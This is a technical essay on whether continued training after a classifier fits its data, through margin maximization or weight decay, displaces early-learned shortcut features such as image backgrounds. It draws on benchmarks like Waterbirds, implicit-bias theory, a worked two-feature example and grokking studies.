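# Whether late margin maximization displaces early-learned shortcut features

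## Shortcut features, margins and the two phases of training

An image classifier trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds can get most photographs right from the background alone, because waterbirds such as gulls and pelicans usually appear over water and most other birds over land. But a classifier that uses only the background fails on a gull in a forest. To study this failure, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had a water background (ocean or lake) and 95% of the landbirds had a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). After 300 passes over these images, a standard ResNet50 network classified all of them correctly. On new images, its average accuracy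 was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%.

The background here is a shortcut feature, and networks tend to learn such features early. But training rarely stops as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. With the usual loss function, the parameters keep changing and, according to theorems proved since 2017, move towards a classifier that separates the training examples by a wide margin. This late movement could displace the shortcut, so that the bird influences the decision more and the background less. It could also leave the shortcut entrenched, with the same share of the decision as before, or strengthen it.

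Displacement and entrenchment of the shortcut are both plausible. A network that relies on the background has its smallest margins on images whose background contradicts the label, and late training concentrates on small-margin examples, which favours displacement. But a network that already classifies nearly everything correctly gets little signal to learn anything new (gradient starvation), which favours entrenchment. The widest-margin classifier may also rely on the shortcut if the shortcut is so prominent in the input that a small weight on it produces a large margin. Which mechanism prevails matters for whether longer training can repair a model, and for goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

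### Features and groups

A shortcut feature is an input property that predicts the label in training but not reliably outside it. A core feature determines the label wherever people use the model. The same property can be either, depending on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that if the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the shortcut. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection creates, for instance when all the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

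Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) formally define core and shortcut features in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Two inputs share the value of a core feature exactly when they share a label. A shortcut feature is defined relative to another feature and a particular network. The definition uses pairs of inputs that differ in one of the two features and agree in the other, and compares how far each feature pulls the network's outputs away from the true labels.

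Training examples belong to majority groups if the shortcut gives them the right label and to minority groups if it gives them the wrong one. The minority share p is the fraction of training examples in minority groups. Waterbirds was built with p = 0.05, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues made a second benchmark from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, using hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Standard training on this benchmark gave 94.8% average test accuracy and 41.1% on the worst group.

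That last figure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the shortcut. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% on the majority groups of Waterbirds and 0% on the minority groups. Weighting the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, would give it an average of 95%, only 2.3 points below the trained network's 97.3%.

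In contrast to the 60.0%, training accuracy was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The network fitted the training images that contradict the shortcut, perhaps by memorizing some of them, but did not learn a rule that works reliably on new images of the same kind. A correctly classified minority example in the training set is therefore weak evidence that the core feature has displaced the shortcut.

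### Why training continues after the last error

Take two classes with labels +1 and −1, and a network that outputs a single number whose sign is its answer. The margin m of an example is this output multiplied by the label. It is positive when the network classifies the example correctly, and it grows as the output moves further onto the correct side of zero. The logistic loss of the example is

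log(1 + exp(−m)).

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, extends this formula to any number of classes. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. The slope of the formula with respect to m is −1/(1 + exp(m)), so each example contributes to the update a change that would increase its own margin, weighted by 1/(1 + exp(m)).

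| Margin m | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

An example at margin 10 has less than a ten-thousandth of the pull of an example on the decision boundary, so it has practically no effect on training. Its loss is still not zero, because exp(−m) is positive for every finite m. Once all margins are positive, a linear classifier can always lower the loss by scaling up its weights, which multiplies every margin by the same factor. The weights therefore grow without limit, and training never reaches a minimum. Squared loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum at a finite output, where its gradient is zero.

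As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins account for more of the gradient. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the one with the smaller margin weighs 2.3 times as much in the gradient. Once the weights have grown enough to make those margins 10 and 20, it weighs about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, the gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins, however few they are. Here, the early phase means training until the network fits the data, and the late phase means the training after that, when the margin keeps growing.

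### Where the late phase leads

For linear classifiers, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the destination exactly. They assumed linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin. With a small enough step size, gradient descent on the logistic loss then produces, after t steps, the weights

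w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder.

Here ŵ is the max-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Among classifiers with the same parameter norm (the length of the parameter vector), the one in the direction of ŵ has the largest minimum training margin. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded while log t grows, so the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ. Rescaling w doesn't change the classifier's answers, so only its direction matters. The starting point does not affect this limit, so in a linear model enough late training undoes whatever the early phase did.

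The number of steps needed to get close to the max-margin direction can be very large. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error means squaring the number of steps, so a thousand steps become a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. By epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass over the data), its training error had reached 0%. Over the next 2,000 epochs, the weight norm rose from 25.9 to 27.54 and the validation error moved from 8.92% to 8.9%. Actual training runs may therefore never come near the classifier described by a theorem about the limit.

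The guarantee is also weaker for neural networks. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks qualify if they have no bias terms, and L is then the number of layers. The analysis starts when the summed logistic loss falls below ln 2, about 0.693. A single misclassified example would add at least that much to the loss, so from then on the network classifies every example correctly. Lyu and Li divided the smallest margin by the parameter norm to the power L, so that networks with different parameter norms can be compared. They proved that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases in this late phase, and that any direction the parameters converge to is a KKT point of the margin problem. A KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker)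 point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, much as a point of zero gradient does for an unconstrained one.

A KKT point of the margin maximization problem need not have the largest margin, even among nearby points. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, studied gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. They showed that it reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. For two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a dataset on which training from random initial weights converges, with positive probability, to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. Where a nonlinear network ends up can therefore depend on where the early phase left it, so the theorem for linear classifiers does not establish whether late margin maximization displaces shortcut features in these networks.

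Later work gives the same kind of guarantee for more realistic training. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks with residual connections and other activation functions, provided they are nearly homogeneous and separate the data strongly enough. The choice of optimizer changes which margin grows. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) assumes a decaying learning rate and parameters that converge in direction. Under these conditions, the widely used optimizer Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the largest single parameter, and the newer Muon tends towards one relative to the spectral norm of the weight matrices (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector). Two norms can rank the same pair of classifiers differently, so what happens to a shortcut could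 in principle depend on the optimizer too.

The core feature does not appear in any of these theorems. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds link a large margin to good generalization. But these bounds apply to new examples from the training distribution, and in Waterbirds 95% of such examples show the bird against its expected background.

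### Why the shortcut comes first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple functions first, and sometimes only those. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. Its training images stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, so that a zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label almost perfectly, and one architecture reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Yet four standard architectures trained on the stacked images used only the digit. Swapping in random photographs did not change their performance, while swapping in random digits reduced it to chance. However, no training image contradicted the digit, so this is the case p = 0, in which the data do not penalize reliance on the shortcut.

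When some training examples contradict the shortcut, the order of learning stays the same, at least at first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss. The label depends on whether two input coordinates agree, which no linear function can compute. A third coordinate, the shortcut, equals the label in all but a share p of the examples. The network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially and dominates its other weights. The large margins on the majority group, where the shortcut matches the label, then slow all further learning.

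If p shrinks quickly enough as the input dimension grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the shortcut. For constant p, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut. Their network trains on fresh examples at every step and never finishes fitting a fixed training set, so the result concerns which feature the network learns early more than it concerns the late phase.

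A shortcut's strength and frequency, as well as its simplicity, affect how early a network learns it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, while a network behaves like a linear model around its initial parameters, the shortcut's contribution to the output grows faster at first than the core feature's if the shortcut is strong enough in the input, and appears often enough with its usual label, to outweigh the core feature. Results on Waterbirds are consistent with this. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, the network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what a classifier using only the background would score.

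### Early speed and final margin

How fast a network learns a feature and how much margin that feature can provide are separate properties. At the start of training, all margins are near zero and all examples have about the same weight, so the gradient is close to a plain average over the training set. In Waterbirds, 95% of the examples in that average push the network toward using the background. In the max-margin problem, each example instead contributes one constraint, a margin of at least 1, and a duplicate image adds no new constraint. Copying the 56 waterbirds on land a hundred times would make a linear classifier learn from them sooner, but it would not change the max-margin solution ŵ.

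A network can therefore learn a feature early even if that feature gives only a small margin. In one of the synthetic datasets of Shah and colleagues, a single coordinate separates the classes with one straight cut, while each of the others needs several. A classifier that combined all d coordinates would have a margin of order √d, but the trained networks used only the simple coordinate and got a margin that does not grow with d. They also proved a version of this result for a one-hidden-layer network, but with the hinge loss, whose gradient is zero once the margin passes a threshold. The proof shows that the network relies on the simple coordinate early in training, but leaves open how maximizing the margin indefinitely would affect that reliance.

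In Li and colleagues' experiments on Colored-MNIST, where a digit's colour serves as the shortcut, the network learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. However, their theoretical analysis assumes squared loss, which does not drive the margin to grow indefinitely, so this reversal alone is not evidence for margin maximization.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, describe a case where the late phase provably overturns the early one. In grokking, a network fits its training data but begins to generalize only much later. In their experiment, a network learning addition modulo 97 reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps while its test accuracy stayed near chance, then jumped to 100% test accuracy by ten million steps. They proved that, for homogeneous networks with large initial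 weights and a small penalty on the parameter norm, training stays near the solution of a linearized model for a long time, then switches sharply to a KKT point of the margin-maximization problem.

The same mechanism can make generalization worse. Lyu and colleagues also built a dataset on which the early solution generalizes perfectly and the late one does not, so test accuracy stays high for a long time and then collapses. They named this "misgrokking". In their linear classification examples, accuracy jumped when a rule using only three inputs separated the classes, and collapsed when the data suited a classifier with a large Euclidean margin. These examples contain no shortcut feature in the sense used here, but they show that a late reversal is possible and can either raise or lower test accuracy.

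## A two-feature example solved by hand

With only two features, all of training can be worked out by hand. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, built a two-feature dataset that abstracts the task of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The core feature, the animal's shape, equals the label, +1 or −1. The shortcut feature, the background, equals +B or −B. Its sign matches the label in most examples and differs from it in the remaining share p. The training data therefore consist of four distinct points, repeated in different proportions.

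The usual reasons a classifier might need the shortcut do not apply in this task. The core feature predicts every label, a straight line separates the classes, and the shortcut is no more accurate than the core feature. B is the scale of the shortcut, and the scale of the core feature is set to 1.

### The equations

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Let a be the weight on the core feature, and let b be the weight on the shortcut times B. The margin is then a + b on majority examples and a − b on minority examples, so a and b are the contributions of core and shortcut. The average logistic loss is

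L = (1 − p) log(1 + exp(−(a + b))) + p log(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One unit of its time corresponds to 100 ordinary steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or 1,000 steps at 0.001. The two groups pull on the weights with strengths

P = (1 − p) / (1 + exp(a + b)) for the majority,

Q = p / (1 + exp(a − b)) for the minority,

which are each group's share of the data times the weight of one of its examples in the gradient. Differentiating the loss gives

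da/dt = P + Q,

db/dt = B² (P − Q).

Both groups push the core's contribution up, but they push the shortcut's in opposite directions. The factor B² appears because scaling the shortcut's input by B multiplies both the gradient on its weight and the effect of each weight change on the output by B. With B = 10, the same net pull moves b 100 times as fast as a. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same two features with B = 10, along with many noise features, to reproduce the observation that networks usually learn shortcuts first.

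### No example contradicts the shortcut

If p = 0, then Q = 0 and db/dt = B² da/dt. The weights start at zero, so b = B²a throughout training. With B = 10, the shortcut contributes 100/101 of the margin, or 99%, from the first step on.

The margin s = a + b keeps growing, but the split between the features never changes. The margin satisfies s + exp(s) = 1 + 101t, so it is about 4.6 at t = 1 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000. If training starts from other weights, the split approaches the same value, because b − B²a stays constant while a and b grow without limit.

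Late training does not change the classifier's direction here, because it is already the max-margin direction. The shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 minimizes a² + b²/B² subject to a + b = 1, which again gives b = B²a. The shortcut gets most of the margin because it needs only a tenth as much weight for the same output. On a new example with a contradictory background, the margin is −99/101 times its usual value. The shortcut is therefore entrenched, in the terms used here, and the classifier gets every such example wrong however long it trains.

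*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar outcome in an experiment with photographs. After every dog picture was brightened and every cat picture darkened, the network classified the altered images perfectly, including new ones, but failed on unaltered test images.

### One example in twenty contradicts it

Now let p = 0.05, as in Waterbirds, and keep B large. At the start every example has a weight of one half in the gradient. With B = 10, a grows at a rate of 0.5 and b at a rate of 45, so the shortcut takes the lead at once.

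b stops growing when the two groups' pulls on it cancel, at P = Q. Because b moves much faster than a, it reaches this balance while a is still close to zero, then follows the balance as a slowly changes. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a related model, trained with squared loss, that has the same separation of speeds. The weights on noise features settle quickly, while the contribution of a weakly expressed core feature grows slowly.

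Writing out P = Q gives

(1 − p)(1 + exp(a − b)) = p(1 + exp(a + b)).

For a = 0 this reduces to exp(b) = (1 − p)/p = 19, so b = ln 19 = 2.94, which is the peak of b for very large B. With B = 10, a has already grown to about 0.1 by the time b reaches the balance point, and b peaks at about 2.85 shortly before t = 1. At that point the classifier gets all the majority examples right and all the minority examples wrong.

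As a grows further, both exponentials become much larger than the 1s added to them, and the balance approaches exp(2b) = 19. So b falls towards ½ ln 19 = 1.47, half its earlier value. The halving comes from the shape of the logistic loss. For the pulls to cancel, each minority example must weigh 19 times as much as each majority example. While the minority examples are misclassified, their weights are close to the maximum of 1, so the majority margins must be large enough to reduce the majority weights to about 1/20. Once all margins are large, each weight is roughly exp(−margin), so the two margins only need to differ by 2.94, and this difference equals 2b. Under the exponential loss exp(−m), the weights have no maximum, and Nagarajan and colleagues showed that b never exceeds ½ ln((1 − p)/p) when training starts from zero.

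Between these two stages the core overtakes the shortcut. Setting a = b in the balance gives 2(1 − p) = p(1 + exp(2b)), hence exp(2b) = 37 and b = 1.81. To find out when this happens, note that P = Q makes the core's growth rate 2Q, or

da/dt = 0.1 / (1 + exp(a − b)).

Integrating this from a = 0 to a = 1.81, with b given by the balance, gives t = 24.4. With B = 10, the crossing also comes after about 24 units.

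The minority margin a − b turns positive at the crossing, so the classifier now fits all its training data and the early phase, as defined here, ends. Correcting training errors therefore makes the core overtake the shortcut before the late phase begins. During late training, the shortcut declines further relative to the core.

### The long decline

After the crossing, b soon settles near 1.47 and the core's growth rate shrinks to about 0.1 exp(1.47 − a). Integrating again gives

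a ≈ ln t − 0.83.

The shortcut's size relative to the core is therefore about 1.47/(ln t − 0.83). These are the values along the balance, for large B:

| Time t | Core a | Shortcut b | b/a | Minority margin a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 100% | 0 |
| 70 | 3.13 | 1.56 | 50% | 1.56 |
| 3,700 | 7.37 | 1.47 | 20% | 5.89 |
| 5.7 million | 14.7 | 1.47 | 10% | 13.2 |
| 14 trillion | 29.4 | 1.47 | 5% | 28.0 |

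The first halving of b/a takes 46 units of training time t. Going from 10% to 5% takes about 14 trillion units, because each halving roughly squares t. By the time the ratio reaches 10%, the average loss has fallen to about 0.0000002. At a learning rate of 0.01, reaching that 10% ratio would take 570 million steps.

This example illustrates the theorem of Soudry and colleagues. The max-margin solution uses only the core feature, so the shortcut's contribution lies entirely in the bounded remainder of their formula. Their equation for the limit of that remainder, applied to these points, gives the same two constants, 1.47 for the shortcut and −0.83 for the core.

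Such a decline is easy to mistake for a plateau in a simulation. Nagarajan and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,048 examples with B = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, and plotted the shortcut's weight as a fraction of the weight vector's length. The curves seemed to level off above zero, at higher values when fewer examples contradicted the shortcut. They then proved a bound of order 1/log t for a wider class of datasets.

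The case B = 1 also has an exact solution that needs no assumption about different speeds. The two margins separate into independent equations:

(a + b) + exp(a + b) = 1 + 2(1 − p)t,

(a − b) + exp(a − b) = 1 + 2pt.

With p = 0.05, b rises to 1.52 at about t = 99 and then settles at 1.47. The minority margin is positive from the first step, so the shortcut never dominates. The shortcut would dominate at the start only if B²(1 − 2p) exceeded 1, which for p = 0.05 means B above 1.05. Feature scale therefore determines whether the shortcut dominates early, but not how much of it remains late in training, because ½ ln((1 − p)/p) does not contain B.

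The slowness comes more from the loss function than from the data. If the same classifier minimizes half the squared difference between its margin and 1, the equations for large B give b = 0.9 exp(−0.19t) and a = 1 − exp(−0.19t) after a brief initial rise in b. The ratio b/a reaches 10% at about t = 12, compared with t = 5.7 million for the logistic loss, and b itself decays to zero.

In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of exponential timing in a linear classifier with many inputs, trained with squared loss on a stream of fresh examples. In their demonstration, the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of examples. The classifier first aligned with the shortcut and later aligned almost perfectly with the true rule, on a timescale about 160 times as long. Squared loss can correct the shortcut quickly because its gradient stays substantial as long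 as the margins differ from their target. Under logistic loss, as the core grows, it shrinks the gradient that would reduce the shortcut's share.

### What the contradicting examples change

When p rises from 0 to 0.05, the shortcut's share of the limiting classifier falls from 99% to zero. A single contradicting example is enough to cause this, because it adds the constraint a − b ≥ 1 to the max-margin problem, next to a + b ≥ 1. Adding the two constraints gives a ≥ 1, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both has a = 1 and b = 0. The solution is the same for every B and every p above zero.

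The number of such examples does affect the timing. For small p and large B, the core overtakes the shortcut at roughly

t = (1 + ½ ln(1/p)) / (2p),

which is about 165 units for p = 0.01 and 2,200 for p = 0.001. If a training set the size of Waterbirds, with 4,795 images, had only one contradicting image, the crossing would come after about 12,600 units, compared with 24 for a share of 5%. A rare contradiction can thus guarantee displacement in the limit and still have little effect in a training run of ordinary length.

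Displacement here means that the core outweighs the shortcut. Training does not remove the shortcut, since b stays near 1.47 while a grows past it. Late in training, b is zero only at p = ½, where the shortcut carries no information about the label. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) works through that balanced case and shows that the component outside the max-margin direction stays bounded and converges.

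On new examples with the same feature values as in training, the remaining shortcut causes no errors after the crossing, because a − b is positive. It can still cause errors if the shortcut is stronger than it was in training. If the contradictory background is twice as vivid, the margin is a − 2b, which stays negative until about t = 70. If it is ten times as vivid, the classifier gets the example wrong until t = 5.7 million. How far training has displaced the shortcut therefore depends partly on how strong the shortcut is in new examples.

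### What the example leaves out

This classifier cannot fit a minority example unless a exceeds b, so fitting the data guarantees that the core feature outweighs the shortcut. Real networks can fit minority examples in other ways, as the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds suggests. When a model can use noise features to memorize those examples, even the max-margin solution can rely on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier, and *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) also argues it.

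The example also supplies the core feature as a ready-made input, so its weight starts growing at full speed, whereas a network may first have to construct the feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed an idealized version of this case, a single neuron whose core feature is nonlinear. The shortcut's contribution settles at the same ln((1 − p)/p), or 2.94 for p = 0.05, but the core feature's weight grows in proportion to its size. The time to the crossing therefore depends on that weight's initial size. For p = 0.05, their formula gives about 18 units of time if the core weight starts at 0.01 and about 35 if it starts at 0.0001. They leave the analysis of a whole network open.

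## The view that late training displaces the shortcut

The argument for displacement is that the solution a network learns fastest may not be the one with the largest margin for its parameter norm. If it isn't, further training can replace it even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The two-feature classifier could fit the examples that contradict the shortcut only by using the core feature. For networks that can also memorize those examples, the best evidence for displacement comes from grokking, where the early solution is memorization.

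*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that grokking occurs when a task has both a memorizing and a general solution, and the general one is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger outputs with the same parameter norm. This account relies on weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameter norm that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Cross-entropy pushes the outputs up while weight decay pushes the parameters down, so shifting norm from the memorizing solution to the general one lowers the total loss.

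Efficiency in this sense is nearly the same as margin for a given norm. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem that makes the link exact for homogeneous networks. As the weight decay coefficient tends to zero, the normalized margin of the solution with the lowest total loss tends to the largest possible value.

### A proof of a late switch

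Lyu and colleagues proved a theorem on grokking that describes such a switch in smooth homogeneous networks. They took a fixed set of initial weights for which the network's output is zero, multiplied them by a large factor α, and analysed gradient flow on the exponential loss exp(−m) with a small weight decay coefficient λ.

Multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L, so when α is large, a tiny change in the direction of the parameter vector is enough to fit the whole training set. Because the change is so small, the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features, which are the derivatives of its initial output with respect to each parameter. In this kernel regime, training reweights these features but doesn't build new ones.

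Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the parameter vector roughly in proportion to exp(−λt). A shorter vector has to turn further to produce the same outputs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the turn it needs grows like exp(Lλt)/α^L, and it stops being small around the time

t ≈ (1/λ) log α.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for any constant c between 0 and 1, the network still computes the max-margin classifier on its fixed features at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α. At some point between (1/λ) log α and (1 + c)(1/λ) log α, its parameters come close in direction to a KKT point of the full network's margin problem. Both results hold in the limit of large α.

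The switch is sharp because the required turn grows exponentially. In a network with L = 2, the turn grows from a hundredth of its final size to its full size in about 2.3/λ units of time, regardless of α. The wait before the switch gets longer as α increases, so the switch takes up a smaller fraction of the run.

Lyu and colleagues analysed the switch in a "diagonal" linear network, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs x_k with weights w_k = u_k² − v_k². In the early phase, the network approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of w. In the late phase, weight decay on u and v in effect penalises the sum of the absolute values of the w_k. This favours classifiers that use few inputs, although the theorem guarantees only a KKT point of the resulting optimisation problem.

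If k of the d inputs determine the label, the early classifier needs on the order of kd examples and the late one needs on the order of k² log d, according to standard bounds. In the grokking experiment, k was 3 and d was 100,000, which gives about 300,000 and 100 examples, ignoring constants. The network was trained on 256 examples and generalized only after the switch.

### Modular addition with and without weight decay

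The modular addition experiment used a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible sums modulo 97. Lyu and colleagues found that larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump in test accuracy, as the theory predicts. Too much weight decay eventually made even the training accuracy collapse.

They also trained the network without weight decay, leaving only gradient descent's tendency to increase the margin. Test accuracy again reached 100%, but it rose gradually as training time went from about 10^100 to 10^10,000. They could simulate such times only by dividing the learning rate by the loss, which lengthened the steps as the loss shrank. Margin maximization alone replaced memorization with the general solution here, but it took far more training time than any run at a constant learning rate could reach.

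Grokking in ordinary runs is therefore better evidence for the effect of weight decay than for that of cross-entropy loss alone. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not cover the slower grokking that other researchers have observed without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias toward large margins may act in the same direction as weight decay.

Later theoretical work also gives weight decay the main role. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes how a network trained on regression first fits the data, then moves slowly through the set of exact fits towards those with a smaller norm. This account does not apply directly to classification, where the corresponding set lies "at infinity". In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the weight decay coefficient λ acts as the learning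 rate for new features, which fits the observation that the grokking delay is proportional to 1/λ.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) gives a reason for this in networks trained with squared loss. Weight decay prevents the early, nearly fixed features from fitting the data exactly, and the remaining error causes the features to change. This partly addresses gradient starvation. With weight decay, the gradient of the training loss cannot vanish while the weights stay large, because it has to offset the constant shrinkage.

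### Why the general solution is cheaper in modular addition

Networks that have grokked modular addition turn each number into an angle, add the angles and read off the result. For a prime modulus q and any whole-number frequency k from 1 to q − 1, the correct answer to x + y is the number z that maximizes

cos(2πk(x + y − z)/q).

Morwani and colleagues proved that margin maximization explains this method in networks with one hidden layer, a squaring activation and at least 4(q − 1) hidden units. In every max-margin solution, each hidden unit responds to a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency. They also constructed a network that fits all the data without this structure but has a smaller margin. Their theorem covers training on all possible sums, so it does not compare the max-margin solution with memorization of a subset.

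Varma and colleagues made that comparison experimentally, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To measure how much parameter norm memorization requires, they trained networks on random labels, which allow no general rule. The norm needed for a given output increased with the size of the training set in these networks, but did not depend on it in networks that used the general solution. A rule that already gives the right answer for a new example can fit it without extra norm, whereas memorization requires storing nearly every new example separately.

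There should then be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient and further training undoes the general solution. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full dataset until they generalized, then continuing on a smaller subset of the same examples. Test accuracy fell abruptly to nearly zero once the subset was small enough, and the threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. They named this "ungrokking". Of 200 runs slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, as expected if the two solutions are about equally efficient and both remain.

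These experiments strongly support the claim that the relative efficiency of two solutions determines which one survives late training. They are less informative about ordinary data. Varma and colleagues point out that the sharp transition depends on having no solutions between memorization and the general rule, while a network trained on realistic data combines many mechanisms that differ in speed and efficiency.

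### Late training that destroys a good solution

Lyu and colleagues kept the training set fixed in their misgrokking experiment, whereas ungrokking involves changing it. They drew 32 points from a Gaussian distribution, labelled them by which side of a plane they fell on, and pushed the two classes apart to leave a gap of 25. The true classifier therefore has a large Euclidean margin, but its margin relative to the sum of the absolute values of its weights is not necessarily large.

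After the switch, the diagonal network's test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50%, which is chance level. This network had the same architecture as the one that grokked. In both cases, late training moved the network towards a classifier with a larger margin in the norm that weight decay penalizes, and only the data determined whether that classifier was the correct one. Late training therefore does not favor core features over shortcuts unless the core features give a larger margin in that norm.

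A small change in the norm can reverse the outcome. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied noiseless regression with far more features than examples and a sparse true solution. They constructed a family of norms controlled by one parameter. Minimizing the norm recovers the true coefficients when the parameter is on one side of a threshold, but on the other side the solution is no better than predicting zero everywhere, even though the training error is zero in both cases.

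A late collapse can also occur without a specially constructed dataset. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network without weight decay on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits. Its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and had fallen to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its ability to generalize. Prakash and Martin link the collapse to unusually large eigenvalues in the shuffled weight matrices, and adding weight decay made it milder in the MNIST network. They did not establish that the growing margin caused the collapse, so its resemblance to misgrokking may be superficial.

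### A core feature against noise

Gning and Dohmatob derived explicit times for a model in which a core feature displaces memorization. The core feature equals the label multiplied by a small scale ε. The inputs also include d noise features that are independent of the label but correlate with it by chance in a training set of n examples. Each noise feature has an ordinary weight, but the core feature's weight is a product uv of two parameters, so its contribution a = εuv grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes it slow to start.

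For one of their experiments, with n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give a training accuracy of about 99.9% once the noise weights have settled, if a starts at 0.01, while test accuracy remains close to 50%. The core then grows along an S-shaped curve on the timescale

1/(2ε(1 − d/n)),

which is 500 units here. As it grows, the noise weights shrink in proportion to 1 − a. To reach 95% test accuracy, the core has to supply 83% of the fit. Without weight decay this takes about 3,100 units if a starts at 0.01, and about 5,400 if it starts at 0.0001.

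This model can generalize late without weight decay, and too much weight decay is harmful. The penalty on u and v is at least (λ/ε)|a|, so it is large for a weakly expressed core feature, even though that feature predicts every label. With the same numbers, a λ above roughly 0.00017 prevents the model from reaching 95% test accuracy.

In this model, the core feature displaces the early solution only if that solution can't fit the data exactly. With fewer noise features than examples, some training error remains and keeps increasing the core's weight. With more noise features than examples, the noise features can fit every label by themselves, so no error remains to increase the core's weight, and test accuracy stays at 50%. The model uses squared loss, so neither outcome depends on an ever-growing margin. The noise features also differ from shortcuts, because they correlate with the labels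 only by accident, whereas a shortcut gives the right answer for most new examples too.

### A theory of when networks abandon shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, apply the grokking argument directly to shortcuts. They assume that a network first reaches a shortcut solution with a large norm and that weight decay then moves it to a core solution with a smaller one. If V_s and V_c are the squared norms of the two solutions and η is the learning rate, the predicted delay is proportional to

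log(V_s/V_c) / (ηλ).

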